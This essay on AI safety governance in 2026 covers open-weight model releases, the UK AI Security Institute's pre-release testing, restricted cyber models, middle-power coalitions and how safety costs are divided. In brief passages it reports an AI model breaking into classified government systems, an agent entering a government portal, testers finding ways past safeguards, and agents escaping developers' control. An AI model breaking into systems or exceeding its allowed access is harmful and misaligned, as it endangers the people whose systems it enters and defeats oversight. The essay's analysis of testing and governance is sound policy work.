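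The disagreement is largely about how quickly defenders can act. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. This supports Papadatos's point about timing. A two-week delay helps defenders fix the flaws they know about, but attackers can exploit each new set of fixes in the same way. Stronger closed models could presumably do the same work, but their developers would have some chance of noticing it.

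Supporters of publication can reply that one company's restraint achieves little if another company publishes a similar model. Withholding GLM-5.3 would have helped only to the extent that it was more capable than the next-best open model, and only until another open model caught up. Kimi K3 was already available and better than GLM-5.2, but Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. Withholding it might therefore have given defenders some extra months, but only if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had also held back comparable models.

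These arguments are stronger for some dangers than for others. Publishing a model helps defenders most in cybersecurity, where they can use it to find a flaw and repair it within days. It helps much less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine for a new threat may take months or years. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* suits biology better than cybersecurity, since a developer can leave out specialised biology documents and still have a useful model. Removing everything that teaches a model to find software flaws would probably make it worse at programming.

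The case for testing models before publishing their parameters is stronger. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, which left four days to prepare, and neither institute had the power to postpone publication of the parameters. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models doesn't cover open models. A smaller developer could make such tests more useful by giving institutes its model several weeks before publication and agreeing beforehand which results would delay publication.

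## Whether leading firms and governments value outside contributions

Neither of the institutes that tested Kimi K3 could make Moonshot wait for their results. Leading companies and governments are likewise free to ignore most outside work on AI safety, so whether and how they use it is the best evidence of how much they value it.

Leading firms and governments can show that they value a contribution by giving the contributor access to models and staff, acting on its findings, paying for its work or giving it a say in decisions. Access can be weak evidence, because a developer may grant it to please a government that might otherwise regulate it, regardless of whether the developer values the tests. Acting on a finding is better evidence, because engineers have little time before a release and are unlikely to use it on a report they consider useless. Payment is also good evidence, but its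 absence proves little, since a supplier that others could replace may earn nothing from a service everyone needs. A say in decisions is the largest concession, because the leading party gives up some control.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest case of leading firms valuing outside contributions. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the companies eventually agreed to let British experts test their newest models early. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including several before their release. It examined whether the models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks and whether their makers could lose control of them. These details come from ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025),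 apparently a Russian translation of a TIME magazine profile.

The article noted that the institute rarely published its results or revealed whether companies had acted on them. Developers have since given some examples. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that British and American government testers had found a general way past its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards rather than just block that one method. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

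This is good evidence that at least two developers found the tests useful. It doesn't show how often tests are useful, because the companies chose which cases to publish. A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't show how many the developers fixed, and it is unclear how many the companies' own staff would have found. Once a vulnerability is fixed, the institute could answer some of these questions by publishing the date it reported the vulnerability and the result of a second test.

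British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute's testing. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project supports outside researchers and isn't a fee for tests. The institute would have good reason to refuse such a fee, since it would create a conflict of interest. Other evaluators show that they value the institute's work by using its tools, which they can do without any developer's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, one of those tools.

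The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official, via Politico, who called this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official later confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

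Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a group of American organisations. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, adds that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. The American policy therefore seems to have given Britain lower priority than American organisations without excluding it altogether.

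A test can still be much less useful if it comes second. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before release and gives only the American agencies access until then, British testers can't start until release day. They may still find a flaw that the developer can fix, but they can no longer help it decide whether to release the model. If both countries test at the same time, Britain also gets 30 days.

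The US government had security reasons to study Anthropic's Mythos before other governments did. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay in Persuasion, reports that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed the model had broken into almost all of its classified systems within hours. A government that has just learned this will want to repair its systems before foreign officials, even those from a close ally, study the model.

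Britain regained its access in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had also lobbied for the change. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

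Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. It was probably longer for at least one model, because the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September that the institute lacked Anthropic's latest model.

The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of both the US government and the developers. A British law could require companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but it couldn't make an American company disobey Washington. The company might release the model in Britain later instead.

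Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and that it do more research on verification and on ways to trace what AI agents do. They also see it as an advantage that neither AI superpower created the institute. Relying less on early access would only partly protect the institute from another interruption, because testers who rarely see the newest models will gradually lose the expertise that makes their standards and research valuable.

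### Who got the restricted models

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 instead of releasing it to the public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber in a similar way shortly afterwards. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes who had access to these two models by early June. The table adds two models from September.

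| Model | Who got it | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 unnamed organisations | Use of the model to secure their critical systems |
| Mythos Preview | US government agencies | Access to the model |
| Mythos Preview | UK AI Security Institute | Access for testing; it published its results in April |
| Mythos Preview | European Union | An offer of access, after talks with Anthropic |
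| Mythos Preview | Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system | A briefing from Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | European Commission | Access, by OpenAI's decision |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Cybersecurity defenders whom OpenAI had verified | "Trusted access" |
| Mythos 5.1 | A group of American organisations | Access, while Anthropic sought to widen the group |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | Testing before release |

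A government that wants protection should ask for access to use a model as well as to test it. The British institute could measure how well Mythos Preview attacked a simulated network, but that did not give a hospital in Leeds the right to scan its own systems with the model.

Most of the world got neither. Chatham House warns that many governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. Delays in access matter because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months in cyber skill. A country that gets a restricted model three months late has only about one to four months to fix its systems before attackers may have a similar model.

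It isn't clear why Britain and the EU did better than others. Britain had experienced testers who could tell Anthropic something about its model. The EU had a large market and a regulator with power over developers. India also has a large market, and Japan and Singapore have safety institutes, but none of the three was on the June list. Singapore's later agreement with Anthropic gave it no priority access. With so few cases, the companies' existing relationships could explain the pattern as well as anything Britain and the EU offered.

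Even an organisation with access could lose it overnight, as happened in June under the American export-control directive. Anthropic could not have protected its foreign users from this by promising them access.

### Trading specialised capabilities for access

Several writers therefore think that third countries should offer the United States something it needs in exchange for guaranteed access. ECFR thinks countries need such access to enjoy the economic benefits of AI and defend against cyberattacks. In its view, a country can get access either by accepting dependence on a superpower or by pooling resources with other countries to build their own models. ECFR prefers pooling because a superpower may exploit the dependence, and it cites American demands on Britain for trade and regulatory concessions.

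Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for countries that do align with a superpower. It advises them to put mutual obligations, access guarantees and grounds for suspension into a bilateral agreement, and to keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign models and switch to others if the terms get worse. Assets they could offer include their location, energy and markets.

The United Arab Emirates has already made a trade of this kind. Under President Biden, the United States sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could import. The Trump administration scrapped the system, partly because it would have prevented a chip deal with the Emirates. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* attributes the Emirates' success to having the money to buy chips and the energy to run them. The deal shows that a third country can get American rules changed, but the Emirates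 offered capital and electricity rather than safety work. Leicht also foresaw that Washington might restrict foreigners' access to the models themselves.

Other countries could use their industrial strengths to their advantage. Brookings thinks middle powers have the best chance in AI for factories, robots and other physical systems, especially in critical and regulated sectors. American platforms are less established in these areas, though China is already strong in robotics. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht favours integrating supply chains across the whole American alliance, so that each country does what it is good at. He worries about what the United States could do with a lead of even two to six months in the most advanced AI.

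Forethought, a research organisation, considers a "chips for frontier access" deal in which middle powers would keep supplying chips to the United States, and the United States would keep giving them access to its best models. The chips would help enforce the deal because the United States needs new ones every year and would lose the supply if it broke the deal, whereas a safety institute has no such leverage over the US government.

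The deal could fail once the United States had an AI powerful enough to manage without its allies. For that stage, Forethought proposes giving the allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. The proposal mainly shows how difficult it is to guarantee access permanently, since an American government seems unlikely to agree to it and the switches could be triggered by mistake or by a hacker.

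Safety work may help in a more modest way, by making it easier for the United States to grant access, though it won't guarantee it. The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. Washington has less reason to worry about sharing with a country whose testers have vetted staff and secure premises, and it has a reason to share early if that country reports its findings promptly.

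### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, written in early 2026, Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates have asked middle powers to do the wrong job. He says that outside attempts to influence American AI development fail, get weaker as AI becomes politically prominent, provoke a backlash and harm the countries that make them. He concludes that advocates in middle powers should work on national resilience and strategy instead.

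His main example of failure is the EU's AI Act, an unpopular law that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is well made, but he expects developers to call on the US government for help as soon as a rule becomes burdensome. He also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's law, SB-53, to justify the effort. He is more pessimistic about the United Nations, where campaigners have called for "red lines" on AI. In his view, the UN has no real power over anything a major country opposes, and most of the powerful decision-makers on AI haven't heard of the call.

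The best reply is that these states have never used access to their combined markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr make this case. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their markets only to AI companies that meet common safety requirements, including mandatory tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and monitor incidents together. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency.

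If meeting the requirements costs a developer 3 percent of its revenue, it would rather leave a country that provides 2 percent than comply. But it has reason to comply if fifteen such countries act together, because they provide 30 percent and one set of tests satisfies them all. If the United States threatens those countries with tariffs, however, the developer can wait, and the coalition will last only as long as its members are willing to bear the cost.

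Carrying out the threat would also harm the coalition's own members. If a developer refused to comply, their companies and hospitals would lose its models, including those they need for cyber defence. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes making the threat credible by preparing to switch to open-weight models. But several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and people who run them can get round their safeguards, so carrying out the threat might leave the coalition less safe.

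Leicht may overestimate how hard the developers would resist. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower development if others slowed down too. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) uses their remarks to argue that middle powers should provide the coordination that neither Washington nor Beijing will. A company may accept a rule that binds all its competitors more readily than a restraint it adopts alone.

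Some employees of leading AI firms may value outside contributions. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an advocate at a meeting in Ottawa said people at five leading American companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This account is second-hand, and the meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous. A policy adviser at the same meeting said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause, because the country lacks the bargaining chips. Both remarks can be true, since employees who want middle powers to act don't control American trade policy.

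### Political prominence and backlash

Leicht believes foreign regulation works best when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials agree on the details, companies build the necessary systems, and by the time politicians object, the law is hard to remove. He thinks this is roughly how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, succeeded. Each later attempt meets opposition earlier. AI is now prominent everywhere, and he expects even a Democratic administration to object to European regulation of American AI companies.

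Prominence can also give other governments a reason to act. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the statement is only a call to action and that Britain did not sign it. Still, these governments had said less together before OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government portal.

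How Britain regained access also fits poorly with Leicht's account of quiet officials, since ministers and a king were involved. But Britain wanted access to the models, not changes to how companies developed them.

Better evidence that open pressure can work comes from outside AI. When Trump threatened to take Greenland, European governments supported Denmark and said they were ready to retaliate on trade. He settled for a stronger security pact. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* also credits a fierce reaction from financial markets, so the European threat may not have been enough alone. The article finds more examples of feebleness than defiance among middle powers since Carney urged them to unite in January. Greenland also mattered directly to Denmark, and a coalition may be harder to hold together over software testing.

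According to Leicht, the backlash is mainly against AI safety advocates in the United States. Opponents accuse them of importing European ideas about regulation, and public campaigns to constrain American companies through foreign law have made treaties harder to achieve. Trump's response to Britain's proposal for global AI principles supports Leicht's account. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the principles as a balance between innovation and safety, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

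However, a country can't count on good treatment just because it avoids regulating. Britain had imposed no binding safety duties on frontier developers and presented itself as an "honest broker", yet the White House still interrupted its access. The EU had the most demanding AI law, but Anthropic and OpenAI both offered it restricted models. These cases don't show that regulation helps, and Britain got Mythos Preview earlier than the EU.

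The joint statement by the 20 countries and the EU has so far caused its signatories little visible harm. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed it, and in November the United States still included them in a new agreement on AI supply chains. But the statement imposes no obligations, so the US government might react very differently if the same countries made audits a condition of sale.

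### The cost to the countries that try

Finally, Leicht objects that safety advocates ask middle powers to use their influence on the world's problems instead of their own. A government that confronts Washington over frontier regulation has less influence left for negotiating chip supplies or trade. The advocates also lose credibility at home, for example when they hesitate to support European data centres because these might add another competitor to the AI race. He adds that the movement has few skilled people and little money, so trying to influence American developers takes both away from other projects.

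He uses a paper by the AI company Conjecture and the advocacy group ControlAI to show how far countries might have to go to stop American AI development from outside. As he describes it, middle powers would pressure the United States by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He calls the paper "admirably honest" about what this would take, but considers it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", with large rewards for any country that defects.

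Third countries could exert pressure through the supply chain without sabotage, by refusing to sell. Leicht says that countries with important positions in it "have real leverage", though he thinks using that leverage would be "economically suicidal". His earlier essay mentions export controls on machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography equipment, as "an appealing desperation move". Chipmakers can't get equivalent machines elsewhere, so the Netherlands would not need a large coalition, but it would be the obvious target for retaliation.

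The two sides' threats would also take effect at very different speeds. The United States can cut off access to a model in a day. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chipmakers would keep using those they had and existing data centres would keep running, so the effect on AI development would build up over months or years. A South Korean embargo on high-bandwidth memory exports would probably hurt sooner, because every new AI processor needs it, but South Korean companies would immediately lose some of their best customers. Supply-chain leverage is therefore more useful for negotiating lasting rules than for stopping a particular release.

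A government could still decide that the costs are worth bearing. If it believed that frontier AI might kill its citizens, preventing that would be in its national interest, and Leicht's distinction between national and global goals would largely disappear. He acknowledges this reply but says nobody has had much success persuading governments of it. Free-riding makes persuading them harder. A country with 1 percent of the world's people would bear the full cost of a trade dispute and receive about 1 percent of the benefit, so it would prefer another country to go first. LaForge and Orr's coalition reduces this problem by sharing the costs, while an embargo by a single supplier makes it worse.

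### Resilience and technical contributions

Leicht gives several reasons why resilience is also safety work. Criminals may attack rich middle powers early because their governments are less prepared. If AI replaces workers there, the income may go to American companies that those governments can't easily tax. Countries that fall behind may start wars or try to halt AI development out of desperation. He therefore wants advocates to help governments defend against misuse and plan for economic change. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make a related case that countries should compete to adapt frontier AI to their own economies and governments, a race they think middle powers can win.

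Resilience measures such as better security can stop some attacks by an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, but they can't make the developer build a safer agent. Defenders also need to know what new models can do, and preferably to use them, so a national resilience programme depends on access that the United States can withdraw. Leicht still thinks middle powers might one day influence AI development from a position of strength, which they would reach by pursuing their own interests first.

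His argument is about leverage over development, so it mostly doesn't apply to technical contributions. When British testers show Anthropic a way past its safeguards, Anthropic repairs them because it wants a safer product. Nobody has threatened it with a fine or an embargo, so American politicians have little to resent. The argument is similarly limited for neutral verification, which the Astralis Foundation lists as a role for middle powers, because an inspector can work only if both rivals agree.

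The objection about scarce staff still applies, because an expert who spends a year looking for flaws in an American model can't spend that year protecting British hospitals. However, the two jobs need many of the same skills. Narayan said that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. People who have tested the strongest models are well suited to running such projects, and what they learn about real systems can help them write better tests.

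### The supply-chain accord of November 2026

The United States has been clearer about what it wants from its partners on supply chains than on safety. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration in San Francisco with Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the materials, chips and infrastructure behind AI. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the US government's official name for AI.

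VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a framework covering sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technology includes software, materials, components and knowledge, and the signatories say they will work together to prevent its theft or smuggling. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy supplies and computer networks on which AI depends. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) also recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", though this wording does not commit the signatories to giving any partner a particular model.

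The declaration mainly rewards countries for having something the supply chain needs and for helping to protect that chain. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists the five proposed working groups as innovation policy, adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, safe harbours and security hubs, and SI security and resilience. None is specifically for testing models, although the security and resilience group could do this.

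Membership in Pax Silica doesn't closely follow contributions to safety testing. Six of the ten signatories belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, while India, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates don't. Canada, France and Kenya belong to the Network but did not sign. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault the group for excluding Canada, being non-binding and centring on the United States. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the group's organiser, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

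An earlier Pax Silica declaration rewarded light regulation. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed it in June. It commits them to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Any signatory that joined LaForge and Orr's coalition would have to explain how mandatory tests and audits fit that commitment.

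The November accord may also make some signatories less useful as neutral hosts. China's foreign ministry responded by opposing closed groups and divisions along ideological lines. Singapore has spent two years bringing American and Chinese researchers together, but it has now promised to help the United States protect sensitive technology. Beijing may see this as help with export controls. The United States and China are also discussing safety directly. Before their leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would look for ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share testing methods.

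The accord could still help with the problem Britain had in September. Its members could use the security and resilience group to agree that American agencies and trusted allies will test new models at the same time, with common rules for keeping the results secret. The declaration doesn't require this, and any agreement would probably be voluntary. But the British institute could then cite a written understanding with Washington if the White House again asked developers to hold back a model.

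## Who pays: costs for states and for firms

If American agencies and trusted allies tested new models at the same time, each government would still have to pay its own testers. The burden also includes staff, forgone opportunities and exposure to risk, which rarely appear in a budget.

Some of the cost falls on individuals. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior level at the UK AI Security Institute earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. Other people bear the risk, such as the Kenyan workers who read descriptions of abuse to train a safety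 filter.

### What the institutes cost

Britain has the largest of the institute budgets compared here. The science and technology department, then responsible for the institute, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not state the period the money covers. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

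The US Congress allocated $10 million for the 2026 financial year to CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, according to a letter on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists CAISI's existing base as $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. Slides from NIST (2026) give the requested total as $28 million.

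Canada founded its institute with C$50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists another C$50 million from the national AI strategy of June 2026, but gives no period for it. Australia has committed A$29.9 million, according to hey.paris, a personal website.

The table compares these sums with GDP, using rounded 2025 figures of £3 trillion, US$31 trillion, C$3.2 trillion and A$2.8 trillion. The last column shows each country's spending on its institute per million of GDP, both in its own currency.

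| Institute | Budget | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2026/27 plan | £60 million | 20 |
| United States, 2026 | $10 million | 0.3 |
| United States, 2027 request | $27 million | 0.9 |
| Canada, original funding | C$10 million a year | 3 |
| Australia, total commitment | A$29.9 million | At most 11 in any year |

Britain plans to spend about eight times as much as the United States in absolute terms and about sixty times as much relative to GDP. If Congress grants the request in full, the ratio relative to GDP falls to a little over twenty.

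The comparison understates American spending. NIST's wider AI work received $55 million, including CAISI's share, and American security agencies also test models with money not counted here. Canada's institute also relies on existing organisations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) explains that the research organisation CIFAR manages the institute's grants and the National Research Council carries out its government projects, which numbered 13. This is a cheap way to start, but it may make it harder for the institute to build its own team of testers. The 2024 budget that funded the institute gave forty times as much to computing.

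The British institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026). If 100 people each earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The American request would create 34 posts, but pay and benefits also make up a minority of the spending, about $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase. The rest goes on items such as research contracts, other services and equipment. An evaluation scientist would earn about $144,000 to $169,000, less than the top British rate of about $195,000.

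NIST expects the extra money to raise the number of published evaluation reports from four to eight in 2027. That is $4 million per additional report, although the money would also pay for research and unpublished CAISI tests.

Reorganising a government department can disrupt its work even when its budget is steady. Computer Weekly reports that Andy Burnham's government is disbanding DSIT and moving its work to a new department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

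### Do large allies pay for small ones?

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that large members of an alliance carry a disproportionate share of its costs. They assumed that defence spending by one member protects all of them, that each government decides its own spending after seeing what the others do, and that a larger country values the protection more because it has more to lose.

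Suppose a large country would buy 90 units of defence if it were alone, and a small one would buy 10. Once the large country has bought 90, the small country already has more defence than it would have paid for, so it buys nothing. This is a sensible choice and need not reflect any hostile intent. If each unit costs the same and the two countries decided based on their combined benefits, they might agree on 100. The alliance therefore has too little defence, and the large country pays for all of it.

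Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. Later evidence is mixed. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link had weakened after the 1960s. They pointed out that conventional forces, unlike a nuclear deterrent, protect the country that pays for them more than its allies, so small members had more reason to spend. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) found free-riding among NATO's smaller members, but its extent did not depend on their size. NATO estimates that Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia each spent a larger share of GDP on defence in 2025 than the United States did. All four border Russia, so closeness to a threat can matter more than the size of the economy.

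The largest economy spends the smallest share on its institute, the reverse of what the theory predicts. One reason may be that testing brings Britain private benefits, as conventional forces do for NATO members. Its institute gives the government early knowledge of new models, a pool of skilled staff and some influence. The United States gets much of this anyway because the developers are American. Institutes are also only part of what countries spend on safety, and the developers' own safety teams are probably a much larger part.

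A deeper problem with the NATO comparison is that NATO's members pay to defend themselves against an outside threat, while companies in the leading AI states create much of the risk that AI safety work addresses. Those states also receive most of the profits and tax revenue. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities is covering a business cost, as a chemical company does when it treats its waste. It would therefore be odd to call Kenya a free-rider for not paying to find faults in an American model.

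Third countries do bear some responsibility, however. Some supply the chips and machines that frontier training depends on, some host data centres, and their companies and citizens buy the services. They may also benefit a great deal from AI. The theory fits best where no single party created the danger, as when criminals in many countries have modified an open-weight model. For weakest-link goods, it makes little sense to wait for the largest member to pay.

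### Three ways to divide the bill

People who argue about cost-sharing usually appeal to one of three principles: ability to pay, where richer parties pay more; benefit received, where those who gain more pay more; or responsibility for the risk, where those who create it pay.

A hypothetical regime costs $100 million a year and has three members. Country A hosts the leading developers and has a national income of $20 trillion. Country B is a rich third country with a national income of $4 trillion, and Country C is a poorer one with $1 trillion. The regime prevents expected harm worth $300 million a year in A, $150 million in B and $50 million in C. A's companies do 95 percent of frontier training and B's do the other 5 percent.

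| Payment in $ million | Ability to pay | Benefit received | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 60 | 95 |
| Country B | 16 | 30 | 5 |
| Country C | 4 | 10 | 0 |

C would pay between nothing and $10 million, depending on the principle used. The benefit principle is hardest on C, which would pay $10 for every million dollars of income while A would pay $3. A country with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences has more to gain from prevention, so under this principle it may have to pay more because it is vulnerable.

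Ability to pay is the easiest principle to apply, since governments already publish national income figures. But it doesn't account for who caused the problem, so country A could double its frontier training without paying more. Under the benefit principle, every country has a reason to understate its gain, which is also hard to measure.

Charging by responsibility gives A a reason to reduce the risk, but only if the measure of responsibility tracks the risk. Training compute is easy to count, but a careful developer and a careless one would count the same if they used the same amount. A might argue that users share the responsibility. If the regime charged by use, and A had half of all users, A's payment would fall from $95 million to $50 million. A's developers could also pass the charge on to their customers. If they made 40 percent of their sales abroad and raised prices everywhere to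 recover the $95 million, foreign customers would pay $38 million of it.

The principles can be combined. The 1992 UN climate convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which joins the first and third. Weighting all three equally in the example gives about $78 million for A, $17 million for B and $5 million for C. That is close to the result for ability to pay alone, although the two would not be as close with other numbers.

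It seems sensible to fund different AI safety tasks on different principles. The developer should pay for tests of its own model, preferably through a fund it doesn't control, so that testers have no reason to please it. Members could pay for a secretariat or an incident database according to income, because everyone uses them and no one company makes them necessary. The benefit principle suits extra services that one member requests, such as a test of a model's advice on its tax law. But if C can't afford tests in its own languages and is charged their full cost, nobody will run them.

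### Why fixed costs weigh on small firms

A company has to write a safety framework, hire lawyers and set up a system for reporting incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose this costs $2 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 million, 0.4 percent for one that earns $500 million, and 0.01 percent for one that earns $20 billion. The smallest company might have to employ several fewer engineers to cover the cost.

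But revenue can be a poor guide to what an AI company can afford. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million. A company that can pay for such a run can also pay $2 million for compliance, even if it hasn't sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

### Where the laws draw the line

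Lawmakers mainly use two measures, the computing power used to train a model and the size of the company. The EU's AI Act relies mostly on the first. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

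The EU has no revenue threshold for these duties, but the Act says that simpler ways to comply should be available to small and medium-sized companies, defined as those with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Developers of openly licensed models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies unless the model poses systemic risk.

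Penalties can undo some of this relief. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 million in turnover, the maximum would be three-quarters of a year's sales. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but a cautious investor may still judge the risk by the maximum.

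California's SB-53 uses both compute and revenue. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Duty under California's law | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
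| Publish basic information about a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

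New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally defined its targets partly by training cost. Amendments in 2026 adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The act is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state can also recover the cost of its new oversight office from large developers, which is a small example of the responsibility principle.

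Illinois does not exempt small companies from its rules on AI in employment, which cover any business with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. The rules, in force since January 2026, forbid employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and require them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. A notice costs little, so a low threshold is easier to defend here than for a rule that required months of testing.

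### Competition and the gap below the threshold

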